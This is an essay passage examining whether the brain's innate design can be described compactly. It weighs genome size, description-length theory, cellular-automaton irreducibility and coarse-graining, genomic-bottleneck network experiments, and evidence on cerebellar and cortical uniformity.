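Not all smaller animals have this gap. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (Khan and Venkatesan, 2024) reports that the worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Its genome has about 100 million base pairs. The FlyWire consortium's 2024 map of an adult fruit fly brain shows about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and the fly's genome has about 180 million base pairs.

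| | Worm | Fruit fly | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 140,000 | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 7,000 | 50 million | 10^14 |
| Bits to name a target | 8.2 | 17.1 | 36.3 |
| Wiring list (bytes) | 7,200 | 107 million | 450 trillion |
| Uncompressed genome (bytes) | 25 million | 45 million | 779 million |
| Wiring list divided by genome | 1/3,500 | 2.4 | 580,000 |

The worm's genome could hold about 3,500 copies of its wiring list. In the fly, the genome and the wiring list are similar in size, particularly if the list names each of a neuron's partners only once, since a fly neuron often makes several synapses with the same partner.

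The bottleneck that forces humans to use compact rules does not force the worm to, though this does not mean that the worm's genome contains such a list. The shortest available description of the worm's wiring is the wiring itself, and we cannot infer from the worm's genome how simple its nervous system is.

Comparison with the worm also makes it harder to draw conclusions from the size of a genome. The worm's genome holds 25 million bytes, which happens to be Kurzweil's figure for the design of the human brain. The human genome is about 31 times larger than the worm's, but it builds a brain with almost 300 million times as many neurons. This could mean that the human brain's structure is highly repetitive, or that genome size is a poor guide to the complexity of what grows from it. We can't tell which from these figures.

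### What the egg, the womb and chemistry add

A common objection to all such counts is that DNA does nothing by itself. It needs a cell to read it, an embryo to grow in and a world that obeys the laws of chemistry, and the 779 million bytes include none of these. In the terms defined earlier, the genome's length is a description length relative to a very elaborate interpreter.

*Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* (Silva, Pratas and Pinho, 2020) notes that a human genome compresses to about 580 million bytes on its own, but to only 4 million if the program already has another human genome to refer to. The 4 million bytes record only the differences between the two genomes, so they can't be decoded without the other genome.

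One way to prevent this kind of miscounting is to use the minimum description length principle, which counts the length of the model as well as the length of the data encoded with it. Nawaz, Nawaz and colleagues (2024) use this principle in *An MDL-Based Genetic Algorithm for Genome Sequence Compression*. Counting the model makes little difference for an ordinary compressor, because the program is tiny compared with its output. But a language model trained on other species' DNA has many millions of adjustable numbers, which would also have to be counted.

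There is a general theorem about changing interpreters. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest instructions that make interpreter A produce x, and let K_B(x) be the same for interpreter B. Then

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of a program that makes A behave like B. The proof is short: give A that program, followed by B's instructions. The important feature of c is that it does not depend on x. If x takes a very long description, one can ignore c, which is why mathematicians often speak of description length without naming an interpreter.

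Here, A is a computer, B is a fertilised egg in its natural surroundings, and x is a newborn's brain. If a program imitating the egg and its surroundings took a billion bytes, it would be negligible compared with the 450-trillion-byte wiring list, but forty times as long as Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. The constant could therefore easily be most of the total for a description as short as his.

Nobody has written such a program, so its length is unknown, but some of its parts are probably small. The egg has to start with the right molecules in roughly the right places. Khan and Venkatesan put the number of protein-coding genes at about 20,000. A table giving the amount of each gene's protein in a hundred different parts of the egg, with ten bits per amount, would take 2.5 million bytes. The egg's DNA also carries chemical tags that affect which genes are active. The most common kind of tag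 can sit in about 28 million places, and recording one bit for each would take 3.5 million bytes. Recording the exact position of every molecule would take vastly more, but eggs grow into working brains even though no two have their molecules in the same positions.

The womb supplies oxygen, food, warmth and hormones. Recording the levels of a hundred hormones every hour for forty weeks, again at ten bits each, would take less than a million bytes. The brain of a child carried by a genetically unrelated surrogate mother develops normally, so the womb's contribution must be fairly generic.

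Much of the cell's machinery is generic too. A liver cell reads DNA in the same way as a neuron, and a mouse egg works much like a human one. The differences between a human brain and a mouse brain therefore come mostly from the DNA. This counters the suggestion that the cell might contain a hidden blueprint for the brain. It does not help a programmer much, because a computer has no cell machinery, and somebody has to supply even the generic parts.

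That leaves chemistry, where the length of the program depends on how fast it has to run. A program that worked everything out from the basic equations of physics might be short, but no computer could run it. A faster program would need shortcuts for predicting how proteins fold and bind to each other and how cells move, and each shortcut would make it longer. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has roughly 90 million parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would take up about seven times as much space as Kurzweil's estimate for the entire design of the brain.

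So the objection succeeds against the estimate of a million lines of code, which left out c. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the innate design is compact, because even if the interpreter took up ten billion bytes, the total would be more than forty thousand times smaller than the wiring list.

### What chance and experience add

The genome does not fully determine even a newborn's wiring. De Domenico points out that random variation in gene activity and growth affects which neurons connect, so one cannot predict an individual's connections from DNA alone. Identical twins start with virtually the same genome but develop different wiring. A list of one person's connections therefore contains a great deal of information that came from chance rather than from the genome.

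A description of the brain's design can leave out random outcomes, since different ones would also have produced a working brain. Only someone who wants to copy a particular brain has to record the outcomes that occurred in it.

Experience adds more information. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) estimates how much the synapses could store by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each and 4.7 bits per synapse, which is enough to distinguish about 26 different strengths. This gives 2.8 × 10^15 bits, or about 350 trillion bytes. The estimate doesn't depend on the paper's larger thesis about computers, which is controversial. Learning can also create and remove synapses, so some of the 450 trillion bytes in the wiring list come from experience.

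This is a limit on capacity, and a person probably learns far less. Filling 2.8 × 10^15 bits in eighty years would mean retaining about 1.1 million bits every second, asleep or awake. Retaining one bit per second would give about 315 million bytes over the same period, and a hundred bits per second about 32 billion. Nobody knows the true rate, and conscious recall is a poor guide to it because skills and habits take up space too. But even 315 million bytes is about five times the size of the constrained part of the genome, on the estimate by Rands and colleagues. An adult's learned state is therefore probably larger than the genetic information that made the learning possible, and it might be millions of times larger.

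The genome's size thus limits only the instructions for building a brain that has not yet learned anything, and only if a cell and the laws of chemistry are already given. The genome is the only short description of a human brain that we know of, and it works by specifying molecules. Its brevity is not evidence that an equally short description could be written in terms of neurons.

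## Whether a short set of rules gives a simpler working model

Kurzweil's example shows that a short description can take a lot of computation to use. A computer colours a point of the Mandelbrot set by applying z = z² + c until it can tell whether z keeps growing. If c is 0.26, z passes 2 after about 30 rounds. If c is 0.2501, this takes about 310 rounds, and if c is 0.250001, about 3,140. The formula stays the same length, but the number of rounds grows without limit as c approaches the edge of the set.

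A program can avoid this work for points in the large heart-shaped region in the middle, because a simple test identifies them. But mathematicians found that test by studying the set, and the length of the formula did not indicate that such a test existed. Nobody has a similar test for the whole intricate border, which is the part people make pictures of.

### The time it takes to run a short rule

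In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of this kind of computing time. An object's logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. More exactly, it is the running time of the fastest program that produces the object and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. The allowance of s bits keeps the measure from depending on a program that saves one bit by running for a million years.

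An object is deep if it has a short description but producing the object from that description takes a long time. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their program has to contain the whole list and only needs to print it. A newborn's brain is probably deep, since its genome is short but takes nine months of chemistry to produce a baby.

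Depth measures how much work it takes to make something from scratch, and copying it can take much less. Someone with a printout of a deep sequence can photocopy it as fast as any other page. Depth is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to grow a brain in a computer. For someone who scans an adult brain, the problem is how much work it takes to get from the brain's present state to its next one.

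Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, studied that problem with cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and at every step all the cells change together according to their own value and those of their two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight bits define a rule, and there are 256 such rules. In Rule 30, as *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) writes it, the new value is L XOR (C OR R), where L, C and R are the left, centre and right cells. OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Starting from a single 1, the first five steps are:

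```
start    0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0
step 1   0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0
step 2   0 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0
step 3   0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 0
step 4   0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0
step 5   1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and continues with no pattern that anyone has found. To find its millionth entry, we run the rule for a million steps. Rule 90, which sets each new value to L XOR R, has a description of exactly the same length. But when it starts from a single 1, it produces the pattern of odd and even numbers in Pascal's triangle, so a formula gives any cell in the millionth row directly. Evidently, we can't tell from a rule's length whether it has a shortcut.

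Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if nobody can find its state after t steps with much less work than running all t steps. He suspected that most complicated-looking automata are irreducible, though he had no proof for Rule 30. According to *Conways game of life as an analogue to a habitable world* (2024), he thought the brain was irreducible too, so that no simple algorithm could predict a later state even from its exact current state.

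If Wolfram is right about the brain, its irreducibility means that no one can predict what a person will do without running something equivalent to the person. This does not rule out emulation, because an emulation runs through each step in order and doesn't need to predict the outcome early. Irreducibility among the molecules would be a problem only if it also meant that no coarser description could track them. Experiments on the automata show that *Conways game of life* goes too far when it defines an irreducible system as one that no simpler system can approximate.

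### Coarse versions of complicated rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to find a coarse version of each of the 256 rules. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and looked for a way to replace each block by a single coarse cell. They also needed a new rule B for the coarse cells. If A is the original rule and P is the replacement, the condition is

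P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x

Running the original rule for N steps and then blurring the result must give the same row as blurring first and then running the coarse rule for one step. This requirement is an exact form of scale separation.

Rule 146 is a good example because its output looks random. A cell becomes 1 if the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and made each coarse cell 1 only if all three cells in its block were 1. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Rule 128 is completely predictable, since every solid stretch of 1s shrinks by one cell at each end per step. Running it takes a ninth as many cell updates, because there are a third as many cells and a third as many steps.

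Rule 128 correctly predicts how large solid blocks in Rule 146 decay, but nothing else about the pattern. A change to a single cell in a mixed block can spread through Rule 146 indefinitely without ever appearing in the coarse version. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish such coarse versions from those that discard only differences that soon die out. The latter keep everything that matters in the long run, while a coarse version like Rule 128 is useful only to someone who doesn't care about the details it leaves out.

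Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The sixteen exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the rules obtained from them by swapping left and right or 0 and 1. They did not know whether these rules have no coarse version or whether their computers were too slow to find one. When the coarse cells had two values, they could check every possible replacement only for blocks of up to four cells, because the number of replacements grows so fast with block size.

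Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a search that abandons a candidate as soon as it breaks the condition. This let them check every pair of the 256 rules for blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop, where trying every candidate would have taken far longer than the age of the universe. They found 56 new coarse versions, all with blocks of five or six cells. The same sixteen rules, including Rule 30, still had none, and no one knew how to prove that a rule has no coarse version at any block size.

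The figure of 240 makes coarse models look more successful than they are. Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, and when Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote, it was the only one of the 256 rules that anyone had proved irreducible. It has a coarse version in which a coarse cell is 1 only if its block reads 01010. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so the coarse version makes the correct but worthless prediction that every coarse cell is 0 after the first step. More than half of Song and Grochow's 56 additions are of this kind. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a version of Rule 110 that keeps all the lasting behaviour, but it uses blocks of six cells and merges only two of the 64 possible block states, so it saves very little.

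A result in their longer paper supports Kurzweil more strongly. Grouping cells into blocks of two turns a two-valued rule into a four-valued one, and about a third of the 256 rules have a coarse version at that size. Among four-valued rules chosen at random, only about one in 16 million has a coarse version. The rates differ because the block versions have short descriptions. Eight bits still generate each of them, whereas a typical four-valued rule has to be written out as a long table. For this reason, Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost all automata have a coarse version at a large enough scale. They also required the coarse version to match the original exactly, so approximate versions may exist where they found none.

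This conjecture comes closer than anything in Kurzweil's texts to justifying the step from a short design to a coarse model. But it is unproven, and it concerns systems in which every cell is identical and affects only its immediate neighbours. Neurons come in many types and have long-range connections that differ from cell to cell. Even if true, the conjecture would establish only that some coarse version exists, whereas a coarse version of a brain has to preserve thought and behaviour.

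### A learned shortcut for proteins

In biology, a shortcut has replaced a molecular simulation that seemed unavoidable. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. To simulate this, a computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms slightly, and repeats the process for each millionth of a billionth of a second of folding. Simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second requires about 10^12 steps.

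DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 skips all of them. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 experimentally determined protein structures. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because amino acids that touch each other tend to mutate together. It often predicts a structure in minutes, and in a blind test in 2020 its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about the width of an atom.

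The shortcut predicts only the protein's final shape. It leaves out how the chain folds into that shape and most of what the protein does afterwards. An ion channel works by changing shape when the voltage changes, and a single predicted structure doesn't show that change. Newer programs can predict how proteins bind to one another and some of their alternative shapes, but none is a general replacement for simulating a protein's motion.

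AlphaFold's success is evidence that a complicated molecular process does not always have to be simulated molecule by molecule. But its shortcut depended on decades of measurements of finished proteins, not on the shortness of the gene, and its parameters take up far more space than the sequence of any protein or the basic equations of physics. Brain modellers may find similar shortcuts, but they will probably need large amounts of data from working brains to do so.

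### How genes wire a brain by rule

Developmental biologists know of several kinds of rules by which a small genome produces a large amount of wiring. One kind uses molecular labels. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs and newts and turned their eyes upside down. The nerve fibres grew back to their original targets, and the animals saw an inverted world for the rest of their lives, lunging down at food above them. Sperry concluded that the fibres and their targets carry matching chemical labels.

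Each cell does not need its own tag. Cells on one side of the retina make more of a certain receptor than cells on the other, and the brain area they connect to has a matching gradient of the molecule that the receptor detects. A second pair of gradients at right angles to the first gives every fibre a rough pair of coordinates. A human optic nerve has about a million fibres, and listing a separate target for each would take 20 million bits. The gradients need only a few genes, and the same genes would work for two million fibres.

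Timing is another kind of rule. In the cortex, neurons that form early settle in the deep layers and later ones migrate past them, so a cell's birth date helps determine its type and position. Activity then refines the result. Before a baby mammal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous firing sweep across the retina. Neighbouring cells fire together, and the neurons they connect to strengthen the inputs that fire together, which sharpens the map the gradients laid down.

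Kim and Kaiser (2014), in *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome*, looked for signs of such rules in finished wiring. They made tables of the connections among 279 neurons of the worm and among 998 regions of the human brain, searched for the most compressible order of rows and columns, and compressed each table with gzip. For comparison, they rewired both networks at random, keeping the number of connections of each neuron or region and varying how strongly the network divides into modules. The real networks compressed better than the rewired ones, even when the modularity was similar. This suggests that real wiring follows rules beyond modularity. But the human data describe bundles of fibres between regions, so they do not show how regular the connections between individual neurons are.

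Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, thinks rules of this kind are central to how the brain develops. In *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), he compares development to a cellular automaton. He argues that the genome contains the information to grow a brain but not a description of the brain, and that the only way to get that description from the genome is to let the brain grow. Each stage creates the conditions for the next, so a gene's contribution to the wiring depends on everything that happened before it acts.

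This is very plausible as a claim about predicting brains from DNA, although nobody has proved that development has no shortcuts. Like Myers's examples of growth, it matters much less to someone who has a brain scan. Someone with a photograph of the thousandth row of Rule 30 does not need to calculate the 999 rows before it, but still needs the rule to calculate the next one. An adult brain still makes proteins and moves receptors around as it learns, using some of the same molecules that built it, so a model that can form new memories has to represent the effects of these processes in some way.

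In *The Genomic Code* (2024), Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney argue instead that the genome is a generative model, not a blueprint or a program. They liken it to machine-learning systems that compress pictures into a few numbers, called latent variables, and produce new pictures from them. In their comparison, evolution does the compressing, and development produces an organism from the result. Just as latent variables do not stand for particular parts of a picture, stretches of DNA do not stand for particular parts of an organism. They affect how strongly proteins bind to each other and to other stretches of DNA, and all these effects together push development towards a certain type of organism.

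Comparing the genome to a generative model explains how a genome can be small without containing a list of parts, and why Myers could find no brain design in it. It also fits Kurzweil's claim that the innate design is compact. But a generative model needs a decoder, which here is the embryo, and a count of the genome's bytes leaves the embryo out.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) made the genomic bottleneck part of a theory of animal behaviour. The bottleneck is the mismatch between a small genome and a much longer wiring list. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their biological parents. Zador concluded that most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring rather than clever learning.

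Zador saw the bottleneck as useful. A model with too much freedom fits accidents in its data. For example, a person would probably continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a formula with five adjustable numbers can fit those four values and continue with 42. A small genome might protect evolution from the same mistake by leaving room only for rules that work generally. Zador acknowledged that humans are unusual because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Innate wiring and learning also work together. A rat innately tends to form a mental map, but it has to learn the map's content.

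Zador's group tested the idea on artificial neural networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). A large network classifies images, and much smaller networks serve as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label of about ten binary digits, which stand for molecules on its surface. A small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength, or weight, of the connection between them. Running it for every pair produces all the weights in a layer of the large network.

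They trained both kinds of network in turn. First they trained the large network on its task for a few steps. Then they trained the small networks to reproduce its weights as well as they could, replaced the weights with these approximations, and started again. The aim was to minimise

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where E₀ is the large network's error before it has any training of its own, H is the size of the genome G, and γ sets how much the size counts. In practice they chose a size and minimised the error. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on both tasks.

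| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 600,000 | 322 to 1 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 600,000 | 1,038 to 1 | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92 to 1 | 76% | 89% |

About 2,000 numbers were enough to produce a network that could read most handwritten digits without itself being trained on any. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the genome must have specified which neurons connect strongly to which, not just the right mix of strong and weak connections. The method also compressed networks for two larger image collections, ImageNet-1K and Caltech-256.

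The evidence that compression helps with new tasks is mixed. A network that started with weights generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues suspected that both tasks were too simple to require general knowledge about images. They also transferred individual layers from the photograph task to a network that had to read house numbers. Starting with generated weights in the first layer or the first two layers worked better than copying the trained weights. Starting with generated weights in the last two layers was worse than starting from scratch, probably because those layers are specific to categories such as cats and aeroplanes. On the original photograph task, compression improved the network's initial performance but did not make it learn faster.

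These experiments make it more plausible that a small genome can specify useful abilities through rules. But a compression ratio of about a thousand is more than 500 times smaller than the human gap of 580,000, and classifying small pictures is far easier than what a newborn animal has to do. The small network also did not have to preserve the wiring, because Shuvaev and colleagues judged it by how well the large network performed, not by how closely the weights matched. It produced a network that could do the task, which doesn't help someone who wants to reproduce a particular network.

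Compression also didn't reduce the computation needed to run the large network, which still uses all 600,000 weights to classify a digit. Generating those weights adds about as much arithmetic as classifying a thousand images. Samuel Diamond, writing for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Zador's group works, quotes Shuvaev's suggestion that a phone could unfold a large language model one layer at a time. This would save storage, but the phone would still have to do all the arithmetic in every layer. The experiment also doesn't test whether molecular detail is needed, because both networks consist of simple artificial neurons.

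Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021) compressed the learning rules instead of the weights. In *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, they studied networks that start with random connections and adjust them from experience. An earlier method gave every connection its own learning rule with four adjustable numbers, so a layer connecting 100 neurons to 100 others needed 40,000 numbers. Wang and colleagues assigned the numbers to neurons instead, which reduces the total to 800. They tested the networks in random mazes, where an agent can see only its immediate surroundings and must remember where it has been. In very challenging mazes, a network with 1,300 inherited numbers did better than a more conventional one with over 20,000. This resembles Kurzweil's picture of a short design that becomes capable through experience.

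Later work has extended the idea to development. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) looks for ways to reproduce the evolution of innate circuits in artificial networks. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), from Zador's laboratory, argues that randomness in wiring can be an advantage because it makes individuals differ. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the bottleneck to reservoirs, which are networks that usually keep their internal connections fixed and train only their output connections. Its description of the genome's compression as "lossless" cannot apply to individual connections, because identical twins have different wiring.

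Large language models are the clearest example of what a compact design plus learning can achieve. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 700 billion bytes. The published code that defines and runs the model is under a thousand lines long, or a few tens of thousands of bytes, though it relies on much larger software libraries. The learned parameters therefore take up more than ten million times as much space as the code. This supports Kurzweil's view that a short program can acquire broad abilities through training. But it is not evidence for emulation, because DeepSeek's engineers did not copy the internal causes of any brain. Running the model also takes a lot of computation despite the short code, because it uses about 37 billion parameters for every word or piece of a word. Anyone who wants a copy of the model has to download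 its parameters, because the code does not contain them.

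## Checking how repetitive and how fractal the brain is

Kurzweil's two main examples of repetition, the cerebellum and the cortex, together contain nearly all of the brain's neurons. If each consisted of one module copied many times, a modeller could study one copy of each module closely and reuse the results for the other copies.

### The cerebellum

About 69 billion of a person's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of these are tiny neurons called granule cells. They receive signals from elsewhere in the nervous system and pass them on to the much larger Purkinje cells, whose axons carry the only output from the cerebellum's cortex. A Purkinje cell can receive input from more than 100,000 granule cells, and various inhibitory neurons dampen the activity of both. This layout recurs throughout the cerebellum, which makes it an excellent example for Kurzweil's argument.

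But his numbers need correcting. A person has only about 15 to 30 million Purkinje cells, so if there were ten billion modules, at least 99.7% would have no Purkinje cell and therefore no way to send out a result. His count of four neuron types is also too low. Textbooks usually name five (granule, Purkinje, Golgi, basket and stellate cells), and anatomists have added several rarer ones, such as unipolar brush cells, which are most common in the parts of the cerebellum that deal with balance.

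Kozareva, Martin and colleagues (2021) sorted cells from across the mouse cerebellum by which genes were active. They found that basket and stellate cells range continuously in shape from one to the other, but that together they divide into two other types, which differ in how easily they fire and in whether they have direct electrical connections. Purkinje cells varied by region, most towards the back. They also form long stripes that make different proteins, and in mice the cells in some stripes fire faster than those in others.

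Kurzweil expected random variation to account for the differences between modules. Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues (2023) tested a similar assumption by tracing connections in the mouse cerebellum with an electron microscope. The inputs to the granule cells, and the granule cells' connections to Purkinje cells, overlapped more than they would if the wiring were random. In simulations, this overlap made the circuit more resistant to noise and hardly reduced the number of patterns it could tell apart.

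A dozen types of neuron with some regional adjustments can still be described briefly, so the cerebellum's design may be about as compact as Kurzweil thought. But a model with the details filled in at random would lose some of the circuit's resistance to noise.

### Columns in the cortex

In the 1950s the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons directly above and below one another all responded to the same kind of stimulus, such as pressure on the skin or movement of a joint. The preferred stimulus changed abruptly about every half millimetre sideways. Mountcastle called these vertical groups columns, and he came to regard the column as an "elementary unit of organization" of the whole cortex (quoted in *The life of the cortical column*).

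*The Death of the Cortical Column?* (Haueis, 2020) divides the theory that grew out of this work into three claims: columns have definite edges, the neurons in a column respond alike, and evolution enlarges a cortex by adding columns of the same size that each perform the same computation on whatever input they receive. The smallest proposed unit, the minicolumn, is a thread of about a hundred neurons. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, enough for about 160 million minicolumns. Divided among Kurzweil's billion modules, the same neurons would come to only about 16 per module.

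The best-known evidence for uniformity comes from Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*. They counted every neuron in strips 30 micrometres wide and 25 micrometres thick, running from the surface of the cortex to the white matter below, in six areas of the cortex in mice, rats, cats, macaques and humans. Nearly every strip had about 110 neurons, even though the cortex is thicker in some areas and species than in others. The exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, which had around 260 to 280 per strip.

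These counts were careful. Two people independently counted the neurons in the macaque strips and got similar averages. One macaque brain seemed to have only 170 neurons per strip in its visual cortex, but Rockel and colleagues found that its slices were 15 micrometres thick instead of 25, which explains the low count.

Other studies have nevertheless found large variations. In *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex*, Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008) found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varied threefold across nine primate species and the closely related tree shrew. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports an even wider range, with 10,752 neurons per square millimetre in an elephant, 80,064 in humans and up to 122,998 in squirrel monkeys. Within the human cortex alone, *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* found a three-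 to fourfold variation.

Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, repeated the 1980 count with modern sampling methods and confirmed it, so the dispute is not over. Part of the disagreement may come from where the neurons were counted. Both groups that found uniformity counted narrow strips in a few areas, while Herculano-Houzel's method dissolves whole pieces of cortex and counts the cell nuclei in the resulting liquid. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* reports that neurons become steadily denser towards the back of the cortex in seven primate species, a gradient that a few strips could miss.

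For humans, the two sets of figures are also closer than they look. Strips with 110 neurons correspond to 147,000 neurons per square millimetre, but Rockel and colleagues measured 18% shrinkage in each direction when they processed human tissue. Correcting for this gives about 99,000, which is not far from the later average of 80,064, but no such correction can explain the elephant figure.

Whether density is constant or varies has only a limited bearing on Kurzweil's argument. A smooth gradient from front to back takes only a few numbers to describe, so it would barely lengthen the design. A constant density would not show that the circuits are the same, because regions of equal density can be wired differently.

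### Whether columns do anything

Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column*, reviewed fifty years of research and concluded that "the column may have no function". One reason is that some animals lack columns. In the primary visual cortex of cats and macaques, neurons that respond most strongly to lines at the same angle form columns. Rats and squirrels have neurons that are just as selective for angle, but they aren't arranged in columns. Many primates also have ocular dominance columns, alternating bands of cortex that receive input mainly from the left eye or the right. According to Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined had no sign of these bands, and others had them in only part of the visual cortex, although their vision was intact.

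Since the monkeys belong to the same species, this is close to a natural experiment. It is good evidence that seeing does not require ocular dominance columns. The columns may still do something useful in animals that have them, but this would be difficult to test experimentally. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* points out that mutations that disrupt columns often disrupt other wiring too.

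Columns are also hard to separate from one another. Haueis and Margulies report that in cat visual cortex, about 90% of synapses connect to neurons more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn, so a minicolumn is hardly self-contained. Many areas outside the best-studied ones also lack a clear columnar pattern. Haueis describes recordings from area MT, which responds to moving objects, in which the sequence of neurons' preferred directions ranged from perfectly ordered to chaotic.

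Some researchers still defend columns. *Columnar connectome* describes columns of tens of thousands of neurons that are not identical but respond together to a single stimulus. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* lists repeated units in animals as different as cats, rodents and the platypus. One example is the barrel, a cluster of neurons in the rodent cortex that responds mainly to one whisker. But barrels and ocular dominance bands have little in common besides being repeated, so Haueis argues that "column" refers to several kinds of structure, none of which is the building block of the cortex.

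By 1997, Mountcastle himself had given up strict uniformity. In *The columnar organization of the neocortex*, he wrote that modules can vary between large divisions of the brain in their types and numbers of cells, their connections and how they process signals. He claimed a basic similarity only within each division. This position is reasonable, but it doesn't support the idea of one pattern-recognising module repeated a billion times.

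### One circuit with local changes

The cortex could repeat a pattern of connections without being divided into columns. Douglas and Martin (2004), in *Neuronal Circuits of the Neocortex*, found the same basic organisation of excitatory neurons wherever anyone had looked for it. In this canonical microcircuit, signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, arrive mainly in the middle layer of the cortex. Neurons there excite cells in the upper layers, which exchange signals with the deeper layers, and the deeper layers send output to other parts of the brain. The microcircuit specifies which types of neuron connect, but it has no boundaries and does not require neighbouring neurons to respond alike. Most of the evidence for it comes from the visual cortex of cats, and Haueis and Margulies consider it an open question whether it holds for all mammals.

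Harris and Shepherd (2015) argued in *The neocortical circuit* that the areas of the cortex are related like the vertebrae of a spine. All vertebrae follow one plan, but those in the neck differ from those in the lower back because they do different jobs. Likewise, the main classes of cortical neuron have similar connections in every area, but their numbers and the strengths of their connections vary. This view fits the evidence better than either identical modules or a separate design for each area.

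Some of the differences between areas come from their input. In experiments that began in the 1980s, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues redirected the nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the thalamus that normally serves hearing, so the ferrets' auditory cortex received visual signals as it developed. Many of its neurons came to respond most strongly to lines at particular angles, and neurons that responded to similar angles clustered together as in normal visual cortex, though less regularly.

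Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether the ferrets could use this cortex to see. They rewired only one side of each ferret's brain and used the normal side to train the animals to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. Then they showed a light that only the rewired side could detect. The ferrets mostly went to the spout for light, so they experienced or at least treated the signal as visual even though auditory cortex was processing it. Their vision through that side was less sharp than normal.

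The ferret experiments are the best evidence in this debate for a general-purpose cortex. They also show that a stretch of cortex can acquire very different settings from different inputs, so copying the wiring of a normal ferret's auditory cortex into its visual cortex would probably impair its sight.

### Counting types of cell

Two atlases published in 2023 made it possible to count the brain's parts more systematically. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues measured gene activity in about four million cells from the whole mouse brain and sorted the cells into 5,322 clusters. Siletti and colleagues did the same with more than three million cell nuclei from about a hundred places in the human brain and got 461 clusters, which they divided further into 3,313 subclusters. The number of clusters depends on how many cells researchers sample and how finely they divide them, so these counts don't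 mean that mice have more kinds of brain cell than people.

In both species, much of the diversity is in the old, deep parts of the brain, including the midbrain and hindbrain, which help control breathing, sleep and other basic functions. These regions have far fewer neurons than the cortex and cerebellum. Kurzweil's two examples therefore include most of the neurons but leave out many of the types, which a complete design also has to describe.

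Several thousand types are still compatible with a compact design. A table with one byte for every pair of mouse types, recording how likely a neuron of one type is to connect to a neuron of the other, would have 5,322² entries, or about 28 million bytes. Most entries would be zero because the cells are too far apart to meet. The table would omit a great deal, including where the cells are and how they respond to signals, but it suggests that the number of types alone doesn't rule out a design of tens of millions of bytes. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so each type has over ten thousand members on average, and the harder question is how much those members differ.

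### What a cubic millimetre of cortex showed

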